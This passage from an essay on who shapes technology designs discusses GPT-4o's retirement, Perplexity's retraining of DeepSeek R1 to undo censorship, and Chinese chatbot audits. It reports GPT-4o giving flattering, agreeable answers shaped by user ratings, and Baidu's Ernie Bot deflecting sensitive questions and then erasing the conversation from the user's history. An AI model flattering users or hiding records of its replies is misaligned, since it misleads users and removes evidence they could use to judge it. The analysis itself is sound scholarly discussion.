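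When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, while Fortune (2026) says it took days. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying users wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. Feedback, which had earlier removed a fault in GPT-4o, thus helped to preserve the model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only one user in a thousand still chose it, but left it available for the time being to developers who had built products on it. GPT-4o was only 15 months old when OpenAI first tried to withdraw it. Software can evidently become entrenched quickly, through users' habits and attachments and through other products that depend on it.

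#### Outsiders retrain DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Users abroad soon found that it would not discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. DeepSeek had to obey the Chinese regulator and was not going to change this for them, but it had published the model's weights, so others could. Four weeks after R1's release, the American company Perplexity released a retrained copy called R1 1776. Perplexity's experts had listed about 300 censored subjects, and the company had used about 40,000 prompts on those subjects to train the model to answer.

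The retraining worked, but not in every version. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered freely at full precision. When they tested a compressed copy, which stored the weights less precisely to save memory, some of the refusals came back. The retraining had apparently suppressed the censorship without completely removing it. It also did nothing for people who used DeepSeek's own app, including nearly everybody in China. And Perplexity replaced one set of political choices with its own, as suggested by the "1776" in the model's name, the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

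### Whose feedback counts

In all six cases, who complained mattered more than anything except cost. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for neglecting this. He wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could gain influence over more powerful groups.

Companies often rely on users' ratings, which OpenAI found can favour agreeable answers. A user who already dislikes trade unions has no reason to give a thumbs-down to an answer that exaggerates their costs. If most of a chatbot's users share that dislike, training on their ratings will strengthen the slant. The ratings also leave out everyone who does not use the product, as sales figures for tomato harvesters would have left out the farmworkers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight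 to users' long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery, but people can be satisfied for years with a source that confirms their opinions.

Censorship weakens users' feedback further. Pan and Xu point out that politically informed people often ask a Chinese chatbot sensitive questions to test it, and learn little from the reply that they did not already know. People who know less are harmed more because they wanted the facts, but they are less likely to notice what is missing. Some of the evidence also disappears. When asked certain questions, Baidu's Ernie Bot suggested changing the subject and starting again, and the earlier conversation was then gone from the user's history.

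The Chinese regulator does not face these difficulties. Pan and Xu cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that specialised teams audited chatbots to check that a high share of their replies to politically sensitive questions were acceptable. So the regulator looks for faults systematically, and the companies, which know their own systems, can look for the causes. The companies cannot safely ignore the regulator's complaints, and adjusting a filter takes little work. The 2025 campaign completed all four steps that defenders of feedback recommend: release, observation, complaint and revision. But the complaint was that the models said too much.

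Feedback moves a design towards the wishes of whoever can make the designer listen. Popper assumed that people could criticise a policy publicly and vote out those responsible. Where people can't do these things, revising a design in response to feedback can make its slant more effective.

### What autocrats do not hear

Popper also thought that authoritarian planners would harm themselves by suppressing criticism, because they would not find out what their policies were doing. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace applied a similar argument to AI in "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Autocrats already receive poor information, because officials and citizens are afraid to report bad news. A machine-learning system trained on that information will reproduce its errors, and its output will look objective. If the ruler acts on the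 output and the results enter the next set of data, the errors can grow. In democracies, leaders can learn that they are wrong through elections, courts and a free press, but Farrell, Newman and Wallace worry that algorithms that deepen political division are damaging these channels too.

This is a further reason to doubt Harari's suggestion that AI may favour dictatorships. But autocrats still get some feedback from the public. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up many harsh criticisms of officials on social media and concentrated on removing posts that might bring people together to act. This approach lets the leadership learn which officials are unpopular while still preventing protests.

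Autocrats also get much better feedback on some questions than on others. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, and police can count the people in a public square before and after they install cameras. Neither measurement shows whether the public has become more loyal or only quieter. A government could therefore keep improving its censorship and surveillance for years while becoming more mistaken about what its people think. Farrell, Newman and Wallace give reasons to expect such a government to make bad decisions, but not to expect its censorship to fail.

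### Users who change the design themselves

People who cannot get a designer to listen may alter the technology or find a way round it. In his 1992 article "Technological Dramas", the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger described this as a drama in three parts. In the first, regularization, a group with power introduces a design that serves its political aims, along with a story that makes the design seem natural or fair. In adjustment, the people who lose out then reinterpret the technology, find loopholes or quietly disable parts of it. In reconstitution, some go further and build a rival artefact that reverses the original politics.

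The machinists who turned down the speed dials on their machines were adjusting, as are Chinese internet users who replace censored words with others that sound the same. R1 1776 is closer to reconstitution, since Perplexity built a new version to do what DeepSeek's designers had prevented. Both kinds of resistance are easier with some designs than with others. Cyclists in the 1880s could buy another maker's bicycle. Perplexity could retrain R1 only because DeepSeek had published the weights, whereas people who wanted to keep GPT-4o could only petition OpenAI.

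Pfaffenberger's account usefully corrects Winner, who wrote more about the people who choose a design than about what others do with it afterwards. But resistance does not always weaken the original order. In an earlier article, Pfaffenberger argued that the personal computer, which enthusiasts saw as a weapon against large organisations, did not bring the revolution they expected. Those organisations soon bought it in great numbers. Adjustment can even help a slanted design survive. A machinist who turns down the dial has a more bearable day and less reason to strike over who writes the programs. A student who uses foreign software to get round a censored chatbot has less reason to demand an uncensored one at home.
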